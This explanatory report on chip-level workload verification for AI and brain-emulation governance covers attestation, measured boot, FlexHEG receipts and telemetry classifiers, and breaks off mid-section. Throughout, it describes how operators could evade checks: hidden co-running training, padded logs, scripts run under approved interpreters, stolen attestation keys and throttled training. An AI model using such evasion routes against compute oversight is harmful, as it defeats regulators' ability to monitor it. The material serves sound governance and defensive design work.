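# Attesting Which Program a Chip Is Running, and the Limits of Workload Classification

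## What a regulator needs to know about a running chip

Workload verification means finding out what a computer chip is computing when someone else controls the chip and may have reason to mislead. It draws on computer security, cryptography and arms control, and most of the work on AI dates from 2023 or later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design in which firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally save a copy of the AI model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records good enough to show inspectors how that model was produced, and governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could gather a large untracked stock. Governments have asked for much less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that European, American and British policy all relied on computing figures that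 developers report themselves.

A regulator of brain emulations would face the same task. An emulation is a program that reproduces the causal dynamics of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a simulation, which need only match the brain's outputs. Its minimum for an emulation includes nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the wiring down to single synapses, and a model that works at the timescale of neurons firing.

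Nobody has built such an emulation of a human brain. The largest piece of human brain with a synapse-level map is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Even if the project succeeds, its model would not meet the definition of an emulation, because it would be fitted to scans and lack the synaptic map. The evidence on monitoring chips therefore comes almost entirely from AI and scientific computing, and applying it to emulations is extrapolation.

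### Why some authors want copying limited

An emulation is a file, and anyone with the file and a suitable computer can start another copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how this would affect a competitive labour market. As long as a skilled emulation earns more than the rent on its hardware, someone gains by starting another, and the extra copies push wages down and rents up until the two are equal. The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar result in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once emulations of a thousand people compete for jobs. In an interview with Gizmodo, he broke the wage into the cost of the hardware, the cost of training for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations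 to compete. The training cost per copy shrinks as copies multiply, so even rare skills stop earning much of a premium. All this assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing, according to a passage of the book quoted on Econlib. An effective limit on copying would break the assumption that copies can be supplied freely.

Shulman worries more about who would win such a competition. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Emulations that care about their own survival would resist this, so groups whose members accept deletion for a shared aim, which Shulman calls superorganisms, would get more work out of the same hardware. At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage is enough to price everyone else out. National laws might delay this, but a country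 that allowed it could outgrow its neighbours within weeks or months, and they might then drop their own rules.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that if a firm can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, one-person-one-vote cannot survive unless the state regulates their creation. A universal basic income has the same weakness. They therefore propose that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including private computers, though they concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Hanson, who mostly forecasts rather than recommends, thinks worldwide limits on copying would take "strong surveillance, which is hard to manage".

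### Accelerators, training and inference

The chips discussed here are mostly accelerators, which are processors built for large parallel calculations. The most common is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). An ordinary processor is good at running long, varied sequences of instructions, while an accelerator applies one operation to thousands of numbers at once, which makes it well suited to multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator has its own memory and fast links to neighbouring chips, and a host computer sends it programs and data. Governed hardware means accelerators whose use is subject to rules that an outside party may check.

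Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. An accelerator of the Nvidia H100's generation performs roughly 10^15 FLOPs a second at the reduced precision common in AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale brain model would need about 10^19 a second and one to three petabytes of memory. That would take about ten thousand such accelerators for the arithmetic, and between 12,500 and 37,500 for the memory if each chip holds 80 gigabytes. Better hardware or a coarser model would reduce the number, perhaps greatly. On present estimates, though, a single human emulation would require a data centre, so a regulator could start with data centres rather than laptops.

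An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. In a forward pass, the chip combines an input with the weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. For a chatbot, the output is the next fragment of a word, and the chip repeats the pass for each fragment. Using a finished model this way is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Training adds a backward pass and a weight update. After the program measures the error L of the output, the backward pass works through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradient ∂L/∂w for each weight w, which is the rate at which L changes as w changes. The weight update then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest version, w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a fragment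 of text takes roughly three times as much as a forward pass alone. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by a GPU and found training especially recognisable by its weight updates.

Much of the research on monitoring chips is about telling training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat "is this GPU training?" as the fundamental question for governance. The distinction fits emulations badly. A rule against copying emulations would be about running a finished program, which would count as inference. But an emulated brain that learns would keep changing its synaptic strengths, so its stored numbers would not stay fixed the way a model's weights do during inference.

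### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, with a fixed length, commonly 256 bits, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash; at 256 bits, a blind search for such a pair would take around 2^128 attempts. A verifier can therefore recognise a program of many gigabytes by storing only its 32-byte hash. The hash carries no information about what the program does. Recompiling a banned program with a trivial change gives it a new hash, so hashes are close to useless for a list of forbidden programs, though they suit a list of approved ones.

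A digital signature shows that someone holding a particular private key signed an exact message. The signer computes the signature from the private key and a hash of the message, and anyone with the mathematically linked public key can check that the signature matches the message. Altering the message breaks the match, and nobody can feasibly make a new signature without the private key. The signed message may still be false, and someone other than the intended signer may hold the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if a chip signs statements of its own location, anyone who extracts its private key can fake that location.

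### Five questions about one rack

The party that controls the chips is the operator, and the party that checks the operator's claims is the verifier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use the older term "prover" for the operator, who may be a company or a government. In their scheme the operator first declares what chips it has and what it did with them. The verifier then has four things to establish: that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no hidden ones. At the level of the chip, the work divides further:

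1. Is this a genuine chip?
2. Which exact program is loaded on it?
3. What kind of program is it?
4. How much computing did the chip do?
5. Did anything else run as well?

Suppose an operator declares that a rack of 64 accelerators is serving a chatbot, and a verifier confirms from statements signed by the hardware that all 64 are authentic. The verifier still doesn't know how the operator is using them, because an authentic chip runs whatever its owner loads.

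Even if the hash of the loaded software matches the declared chatbot software, the chip could be serving a forbidden model. Chatbot software is usually a general engine that reads the model's weights from a separate file, so the verifier needs a hash of the weights too. Classifying the workload can't replace that hash, because two models of the same size and design perform the same multiplications on different numbers, and both would look like inference.

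A verifier can also use the quantity of computing to detect undeclared work. At 10^15 operations a second each, the 64 chips can do at most about 5.5 × 10^21 operations in a day. If the chat logs account for 30% of that and measurements show 80%, half the rack's capacity went to something undeclared. The verifier still doesn't know what that work was, and an operator can close the gap by adding invented conversations to the logs.

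A regulator could get satisfactory answers to every question so far while a second program shared the chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, set up this situation on a single GPU. In some runs, training alternated with declared inference in episodes as short as five seconds. In others, training ran beside the inference as a second process and used the leftover capacity. In both cases, the chip was genuine and the inference was real. Ruling out a second program is not enough either, because the only program a rack ran may have been the wrong one.

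Ten copies of one emulation run the same software, so all ten would pass a check against a list of approved programs. Counting the copies requires some measure of quantity. But Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. Ten copies at natural speed would then use about as much computing as one copy at ten times that speed, though a rule on the number of copies would treat the two cases very differently.

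Baker and colleagues divide the work of verification into parts and conclude that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because an operator with something to hide will target the check least likely to catch it. They limit their claims to activity on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, because small deployments could fall within the margin of error of physical sensors. One human emulation would be above that scale at today's estimates, but it might not be in the future.

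### Three levels of adversary

These questions are harder to answer when the operator controls more of the machine. The weakest adversary is a cloud tenant, a customer who rents time on chips in someone else's building. A tenant chooses the programs and can disguise them, but the cloud provider owns the hardware and keeps records of chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. If the provider cooperates, it can tell the verifier what it observes. The tenant's best option is to split the work among several providers so that each sees only a harmless piece, which Ansari notes is difficult to detect unless providers share information.

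There is no such witness when a company owns its chips. The company can replace firmware where the chip's protections are weak, and it can falsify the chip's readings about itself, which Gargiulo and Kulp give as a reason to measure power from outside. It can also open the case, and current accelerator security features, which protect cloud customers from one another, were not designed to withstand physical tampering by the owner. Ansari, who classifies adversaries by resources rather than by control, considers well-funded groups outside government capable of two kinds of physical attack: reading secrets from a chip's power use, and corrupting its checks with sudden changes of voltage. A company with the chips in its own building could use both. These risks explain the interest in instruments that the operator cannot touch. In Kimpson's experiment, the operator controls all the software on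 the GPU, but the verifier owns the current probe. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses power readings for a whole facility, also without trusting the operator.

A state can do all of this, and it also has laboratories that can cut into a chip and rewire it. It may have influence over the factories too. Ansari considers rewiring the smaller danger, because doing it to thousands of chips one at a time is implausibly expensive, while a back door added during design or manufacture would reach a whole production run. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary this capable throughout. They judge that classifying a chip's work from outside measurements such as power is then likely to be difficult, though temporary access to the operator's code would help. Ansari proposes that chips need not be impossible to break into as long as break-ins leave marks,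 which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply to their equipment.

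## Remote attestation: how a chip reports the software loaded on it

In remote attestation, a machine sends an outside party a signed statement about the software loaded on it. This helps answer the first two of the five questions about a rack: whether the chip is genuine and which exact program it has loaded. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, outlines the procedure. A device holds a unique key pair and a certificate from its vendor. It signs claims about itself, and the outside party checks them against a policy before granting anything, such as access to confidential data.

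### From a factory key to a signed report

Attestation starts at the factory. Intel, for example, fuses two secret keys into each of its server processors, according to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security firm CENSUS that tested machines in Google's cloud. Intel keeps a copy of the first key so that it can recognise the chip later, but keeps no copy of the second. The processor uses the second key to derive an attestation key, with which it signs reports. Intel certifies that the attestation key belongs to a genuine processor, and anyone with Intel's public root key can check the certificate.

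Computers start up in stages. A small program stored permanently in the chip loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, and so on. In measured boot, each stage computes a cryptographic hash of the next, called a measurement, and adds it to a protected register before handing over control. No earlier stage has checked the first one, so the verifier has to trust it. Engineers call this first stage the root of trust, and *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) advises keeping it as small and simple as possible.

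Measured boot differs from secure boot, which many chips also have. In secure boot, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the software and starts only signed software. A machine with measured boot alone starts whatever the operator supplies and records it. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Ruiloba Portilla points out that attestation is more fragile because the chip must also keep a private key secret.

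Software cannot write to the register freely. It can only extend it:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. Each value feeds into the next, so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order.

To request a report, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The machine puts the nonce and the register values into one message and signs it. Without the nonce, an operator could save one accurate report and resend it for years. The verifier then checks that the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, that the signature is valid, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the register values match the reference values for approved software.

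CENSUS tried to calculate those reference values in advance from a public Ubuntu image and matched one boot register exactly. A Google tool also reproduced the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware. But part of that firmware's source is not public, so the match confirmed that the machine ran Google's build but did not reveal everything the build does. CENSUS adds that Intel can recertify attestation keys, so customers should check the measurements themselves instead of relying on a service's verdict. A government that thinks a rival could put pressure on Intel would be much more reluctant to trust the company than a bank might be. For parties who distrust the chip's designer, Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator and verifier produce the reference values together, by simulating an approved start-up on hardware that keeps the operator's code confidential.

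### A three-stage boot

Real measurements are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash with three-digit results. The hash multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the measurement, squares the total and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 000. The machine loads its firmware, then its operating system, then its accelerator driver. In the second case below, the operator has altered only the operating system.

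| Stage | Approved machine: measurement | Register afterwards | Altered machine: measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 744 | 412 | 744 |
| Operating system | 385 | 649 | 903 | 321 |
| Accelerator driver | 126 | 561 | 126 | 129 |

At the second stage of the approved boot, for instance, 744 × 7 + 385 = 5,593, whose square is 31,281,649, and the last three digits are 649. Both machines load the same driver, but the altered machine's register already holds a different value when the driver is recorded, so its final value is 129 instead of 561.

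The verifier can now tell that something changed, but not what. To find out, it requests a log of the individual measurements and recomputes the signed value from them. The log needs no protection of its own, because a false entry would produce a different value.

In the toy example, the operator could repair the register afterwards with a fourth measurement of 766, which takes 129 back to 561. Finding that value by search would take at most a thousand attempts. With a 256-bit hash, the same search would take around 2^256 attempts. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also restarts the measuring from the first stage.

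### What an Nvidia GPU reports

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have their own keys, fused at manufacture, and sign their own reports. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a successful check establishes, currently 31 items for each GPU. Many record whether the certificates are valid and unrevoked, whether the signature verifies, and whether the nonce matches. Others identify the model, the individual chip, and the versions of the driver (the software through which the host computer controls the GPU) and the vBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU up). One item records whether the chip's measurements match Nvidia's reference values. Two others record whether secure boot is on and whether the debugging facilities, which engineers use to look inside a working chip, are off.

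None of the 31 items covers the application, its container (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run), the model's weights or the job. Intel (2026) prints a sample result for two GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Both have the same driver and vBIOS versions, pass the measurement check, and have secure boot on and debugging off. The result would be the same whether the GPUs were answering chatbot queries or forecasting the weather.

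Intel says a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to that program. The host processor supplies the rest. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, the processor runs an entire virtual machine (a computer defined in software, with its own operating system) in memory that the host's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and encrypt the traffic between them. Client software then collects evidence from both the virtual machine and the GPU driver. Intel's service checks the virtual machine's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, and the client receives both results in one signed token. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the rack of 64 would need at least eight requests.

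A regulator who accepts such a token is trusting services run by Intel and Nvidia as well as the chips. Nvidia also runs the service that supplies the reference values and the one that checks whether a certificate is still valid. If Nvidia's checking service is slow or down, Intel's returns an error and the nonce may expire, so a missing token is weak evidence of cheating. A failed check can also be a false alarm. The Trusted Computing Group worries about false alarms for commercial reasons, because a single one can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned.

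The processor also measures the virtual machine's firmware at launch. Four more registers can record whatever loads afterwards. In CENSUS's test, this included the operating system's core and its start-up settings. Measurement can continue up to individual applications, but only if someone has written software to do this inside the virtual machine. That software could hash the container and the weights file and extend a register with both hashes.

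Nvidia's *Attestation*, part of its reference design for confidential containers, describes another way to extend attestation to the container and weights. Their owner encrypts them and leaves the decryption key with a remote broker. When the virtual machine needs the key, software inside it gathers evidence from the processor and GPU and sends it to the broker, which releases the key only if the evidence satisfies the owner's policy. A separate agent in the virtual machine blocks commands from the host that the policy does not allow. Neither chip's evidence covers a job's particular inputs or the work done on them. The software in the virtual machine would have to keep a record of these and sign it.

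This design protects a workload's owner from the company hosting it. A regulator, however, suspects the owner, and an operator who controls the broker and writes the policy can admit any container. To use this design, the regulator would have to approve the policy and ensure that the measurements included it.

### An approved program can run an unapproved one

A fresh, authentic report can show that a rack has loaded only approved software, but much of that software exists to run other software. An approved Python interpreter executes whatever script it receives, and the GPU driver accepts any kernel, a small program that does arithmetic on the accelerator. The measurement process treats scripts and kernels as data, so an operator can replace them without changing any register values.

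A regulator could respond by approving only sealed packages, which accept no new code and load one particular set of weights. That would suit a company serving the same chatbot for months, but a research group would need a new approval for every edit to an experiment. The regulator must also decide what data a sealed package may accept. For example, neuroscientists use simulators to study small patches of mouse cortex, and the wiring of the patch is an input file. Given enough accelerators and a file describing a whole human brain, the same approved simulator might emulate that brain, and its hash would still match the approved one.

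Measurements are also taken only when software is loaded, so the register does not change if an attacker later exploits a bug to take over an approved program. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware has stayed in place, such as a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, or surprise queries that the chip must answer within a short time. These methods would detect an operator swapping the firmware between inspections, but not one who keeps the approved firmware and uses it to run a different program.

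Someone also has to decide whether a program should be approved. The Trusted Computing Group considers a software hash meaningful only if it is tied to something like an audit. It proposes either one vetted audit that all customers share or public copies of the software with a log that nobody can rewrite without detection. It concedes that an unexplained hash does not protect the customer if a state compels a cloud provider to install a compromised version.

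### An emulation changes while it runs

Attestation of a brain emulation, which nobody has yet built, would have to identify three things: the engine that does the calculations, the wiring of the particular brain, and the brain's state at a given moment. The engine's hash might stay the same for months, but the state's hash would change within a millisecond because the state changes whenever a neuron fires. The wiring would also gradually change as the emulation learned.

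Hashing the state of a running human emulation would be awkward, because the state would be spread over 12,500 or more accelerators and would keep changing. If each accelerator could hash its 80 gigabytes of memory at an assumed 10 gigabytes a second, the job would take eight seconds. An emulation running at natural speed and updated every millisecond would go through 8,000 steps in that time, so the operator would have to pause it or copy the whole state first. The resulting hash would not match any hash on a list. It also would not reveal copies, since two copies of one person would have different states, and therefore unrelated hashes, as soon as one heard something the other did not.

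Attestation would better suit Shulman's scenario of short-lived copies started from one saved file. Every start loads the same bytes, so a measured loader could recognise the file by its hash and keep a signed count of how often it ran. But if an emulation ran for one second and was saved again, the result would be a new file with a new hash.

A verifier would do better to track the emulation over time, using signed records of the previous state, engine and inputs that produced each new state. Nobody has designed such a system for emulations, but two proposals for AI contain most of the parts.

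### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign certificates of the work they do. One certificate might tie a trained model to the code and data that produced it, and another might tie a piece of generated text to a specific model and prompt. The scheme requires secure boot that an operator cannot disable unnoticed, so that approved system software is always present to keep the records. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

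When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will sit. The system software then checks the declaration against the code and what happens while the job runs. It has to look inside the cluster, because an operator could hide a forbidden model's weights in an output that looks harmless. Another check is whether the model meets the rules, for example whether it passed a required safety test. The system software can do these checks itself, or save signed logs for the verifier to examine on secure hardware later.

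Accurate certificates are of little use if the operator can discard the incriminating ones. To prevent this, the chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued in storage that the operator cannot edit. Alternatively, each certificate could record the amount of computing it covers, and the verifier could compare the total with the chips' capacity. A third option is a licence that expires, slowing the chip, unless the verifier acknowledges the latest certificates. An operator might also mix ordinary chips with ones that keep no records, so the design has each chip require proof from its neighbours that they run the same software.

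Remote attestation's main advantage over measuring power or network traffic is that it is more direct. The chip has access to the code and the numbers, while an outside instrument can only support inferences about them. The second step is the hard part, and Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how system software can verify the code and locate the model and data when the operator has tried to obscure them. A general-purpose runtime raises the same problem, because a certificate that identified the interpreter but not the script would be useless even if it were authentic.

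For an emulation, a certificate could list the engine, the inputs, and hashes of the starting and ending states. Two certificates with the same starting state could mean that the emulation was copied, or that the operator restarted it from the last save after a power cut. To tell these apart, the verifier would need to know whether the first run stopped before the second began, so the certificates would also need trustworthy timestamps. The starting hash would also have to cover the full state, which would again require the eight-second pause.

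### A separate processor to keep the records

Accelerators are harder to secure because they are large, change every generation and compete on speed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes putting the record-keeping on a second chip, in a design called FlexHEG. This small "guarantee processor" sits between the accelerator and everything else, with access to all the data and instructions that pass in and out and to some of the accelerator's internal state. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips and the memory. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secrets, including the private signing key, and can also disable the accelerator permanently. The guarantee processor's design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

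Suppose three devices contribute to one result. Each signs a receipt for its own operations, and a guarantee processor adds up the operations and issues a new receipt that records only that the total stayed under some limit. The verifier learns that the operator obeyed the rule and little else about the work. If receipts account for the full capacity of a data centre, they can also support a claim that something did not happen there, such as a large training run.

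Petrie and colleagues include simulations among the workloads their receipts could describe, and represent them as a starting state that a set of rules turns into the next state. An emulation fits nearly the same description. One of their example receipts certifies that a set of chips ran only simulations and no AI for a month, and an operator running an emulation might qualify for it. Under a rule written for AI, the operator could then use the receipt to clear an emulation that a regulator of emulations would want to find.

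Someone would have to write a technical description of an emulation for the guarantee processor to test against. The device can separate permitted from forbidden work only where the computations differ. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for security flaws, where the chip cannot detect whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. The device also could not detect whether an emulation had consented to being copied, unless the rules required a signed permission and the device checked for it.

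They originally had the more ambitious aim of building a device that would enforce agreed rules by itself and never need to report to anyone, so no authority would have to know where it was or who owned it. They now consider that infeasible, at least for early versions, partly because many rules cannot be checked automatically and nobody should trust an untested enclosure that much. Early devices would probably need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations.

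*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers new hardware as well as retrofits and firmware changes, which are less demanding ways to start. One option repurposes the network interface controller, which connects a server to the network, as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers. This avoids redesigning the accelerator, but a controller at the edge of a server has no direct access to the traffic between chips inside it.

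### How close any of this is

Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (engineering but no new research), requiring research and development, and speculative. Where sources disagreed, the lower rating won. The ratings that bear on attestation are these, with inspection for comparison:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
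|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Remote attestation and licensing built on today's commercial chips | Near-term |
| The same, strong enough to resist a state with the chips in its hands | Requires research and development |
| Attesting to properties of an AI workload through a trusted execution environment | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG receipts | Requires research and development |
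| Several governments' keys needed to start a training run | Speculative |

Ansari's near-term rating applies to identifying chips and firmware. Reporting on the workload, which a regulator of copying would need, is rated one level lower. One of Ansari's reasons was that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs. Intel's June 2026 documentation describes attesting eight GPUs together, which weakens that objection, but checking eight chips in one request is still far short of certifying one job across thousands.

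FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Ansari says nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of an accelerator's traffic passes through a second processor. Ansari also cites an estimate that hardware for metering computing on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. A regulator who ordered such chips today would have to wait until the early 2030s at best, and the older chips would still be running.

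### When the operator opens the case

Attestation depends on the chip keeping its key secret and its programs isolated. Researchers with physical access have broken commercial trusted execution environments, and software attacks have also succeeded. Baker and colleagues describe the record as mixed at best, with several cases in which individuals on small budgets bypassed the security features of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. However, while ways around the iPhone's secure boot were common in the early 2010s, the publicly known ones now work only on phones that have not been updated for years.

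Vendors' guarantees generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks, as Ansari notes, but here the adversary may own the building that houses the chip. The Trusted Computing Group also warns that a malicious host can still learn about a protected program, or influence it, through side channels, which are the physical traces that computing leaves.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single compromised job. Its holder can use any computer to forge a report that passes verification as that chip's, whatever the chip is actually doing. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after the verifier discovers the theft, which is why there is interest in seals, cameras and random inspections. A manufacturer can fix some firmware flaws with an update, and attestation can help confirm that every machine received it. Flaws in the circuits or in permanently stored firmware last for the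 life of the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### If the signatures themselves fail

If the signature scheme were broken, an operator could forge a report without touching the hardware. Intel's attestation keys use elliptic-curve cryptography, which is secure only as long as a particular mathematical problem stays hard. Unlike a scheme in an ordinary program, one built into the hardware can't be changed by an update, so owners have to replace the chip if cryptographers abandon the scheme. Ansari lists this among the known limitations of trusted execution environments.

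This became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself. The statement does not name any algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

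It is unclear from the statement whether the signatures in attestation hardware are affected. The post-quantum standards are meant to replace elliptic-curve signatures, among other schemes, but that is only a reason for caution. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wants systems built so that their owners can replace one algorithm with another.

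Governed hardware would need the same flexibility from the start, in both the root of trust and the software above it. A break would also cast doubt on reports that a verifier had already stored, because someone might have discovered the weakness earlier and kept it secret.

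## Classifying workloads from a chip's own counters

Attestation can identify the software on a chip, but a general-purpose program may be doing almost anything. In workload classification, the verifier uses outside signs to infer what kind of program the chip is running, without reading the program or its data.

The crudest sign of a customer's workload is how much hardware they rent, which a cloud provider knows from its billing records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, note that a customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be training a large model. Any finer classification requires telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often collect such readings already, to understand customers' jobs and improve their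 services.

### What the counters record

Software can read an Nvidia GPU's counters through the Nvidia Management Library, or NVML. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses nine readings available on every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016. Two measure utilisation, as the share of time in which at least one kernel was running and the share in which the chip was reading or writing memory. The others are the amount of memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the arithmetic units and of the memory, and the traffic in each direction on the bus between the GPU and its host.

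Polling these counters once a second does not measurably slow the job. The readings contain no model weights or customer data, which makes them easier for cloud customers to accept than an inspection of their code. But they are very coarse. An H100 can do 10^15 operations in the second between readings, and a GPU can show 100% utilisation while running a single small kernel that leaves most of its arithmetic units idle.

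### Why different computations leave different traces

Programs differ in their arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations they do for each byte they fetch from memory. An H100 can fetch only about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so a program needs roughly 300 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. When a chatbot writes an answer for one user, the chip fetches every weight again for each new fragment of a word. A weight typically takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about one operation per byte and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. In training, the chip processes thousands of fragments together and reuses each weight for all of them, so the arithmetic units stay busy and the chip draws more power.

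However, intensity alone is not enough to recognise training. Like training, a chatbot reading a long prompt handles many fragments at once, as does a program labelling a large batch of photographs. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 borderline non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 had intensities in the range typical of training.

Patterns over time help to separate these cases. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update for hours or weeks, often with regular pauses to load data or save the model. It usually fills the memory early with gradients and other working values, after which memory use levels off. Inference depends on when users send requests, so it tends to come in bursts. Readings taken once a second cannot resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds, so they miss many individual training steps and mostly capture slower patterns, such as these pauses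 and bursts.

The backward pass also roughly triples the energy needed for each piece of text. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot avoid this without giving up the weight updates, and therefore training. But this does not rule out hidden training, because an operator could bring energy use down to the level of inference by training on a third as much text per hour. Training would then take three times as long, which would make it expensive.

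### Early work at MIT

Much of the early research on classification came from people who wanted to run computing centres more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released readings from 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster and invited others to build classifiers for them. Each job was labelled with its neural network design, one of 26. The GPU data consisted of seven readings, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power, taken about nine times a second for a minute.

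Tang and colleagues reduced each minute to 28 numbers, which recorded how much each reading varied and how each pair of readings varied together. They gave these to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It identified the right design 93% of the time from a minute in the middle of a job. The best result for the first minute was 83%, possibly because jobs of every design start by loading and preparing data in much the same way.

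The random forest could distinguish one network from another, but because all 3,430 jobs were AI training, it was not tested on distinguishing training from inference, or AI from other workloads such as weather forecasting. Ansari nonetheless cites later work on this dataset as showing that classifiers can identify AI training with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues cite the same figure but caution that classification would be harder in real data centres, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with unusually uniform software. They also think even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

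### From readings to a decision

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to tell whether a GPU is training a model or doing anything else, which could not be determined from the MIT data. Its main version calculates 166 features from the 270 numbers in each 30-second window of telemetry. Most are ordinary statistics, such as the mean, maximum and spread of each reading. Fifteen are autocorrelations, which measure how closely utilisation, memory use or power resembles its own value some seconds earlier. The rest include the ratio of power to utilisation, how fast memory fills up, and the share of time the GPU is idle.

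An invented example shows why autocorrelation is useful. Suppose a GPU that is training draws 700 watts for four seconds, drops to 300 watts for one second while it waits for data, and then repeats. Over 30 seconds its mean power is 620 watts and its standard deviation is 160 watts. A second GPU answers users' requests and happens to produce the same 30 readings in random order, so its mean and standard deviation are identical. The autocorrelation of the power x at a lag of k seconds is

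r(k) = average of (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) ÷ variance of x

where m is the mean. At a lag of five seconds, the training GPU scores exactly 1, because every reading equals the one five seconds before it. The other GPU will probably score close to 0.

The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose to deploy uses two random forests. The first uses all the features to decide whether the workload is AI. If it is, the second decides whether it is training or inference. The second forest does not receive the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, because these depend heavily on the model and the chip, and an operator could adjust them to imitate another kind of workload.

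The classifier outputs a probability that the GPU is training, and the verifier chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider that wanted to avoid wrongly accusing its customers would set a higher one.

### Training against everything else

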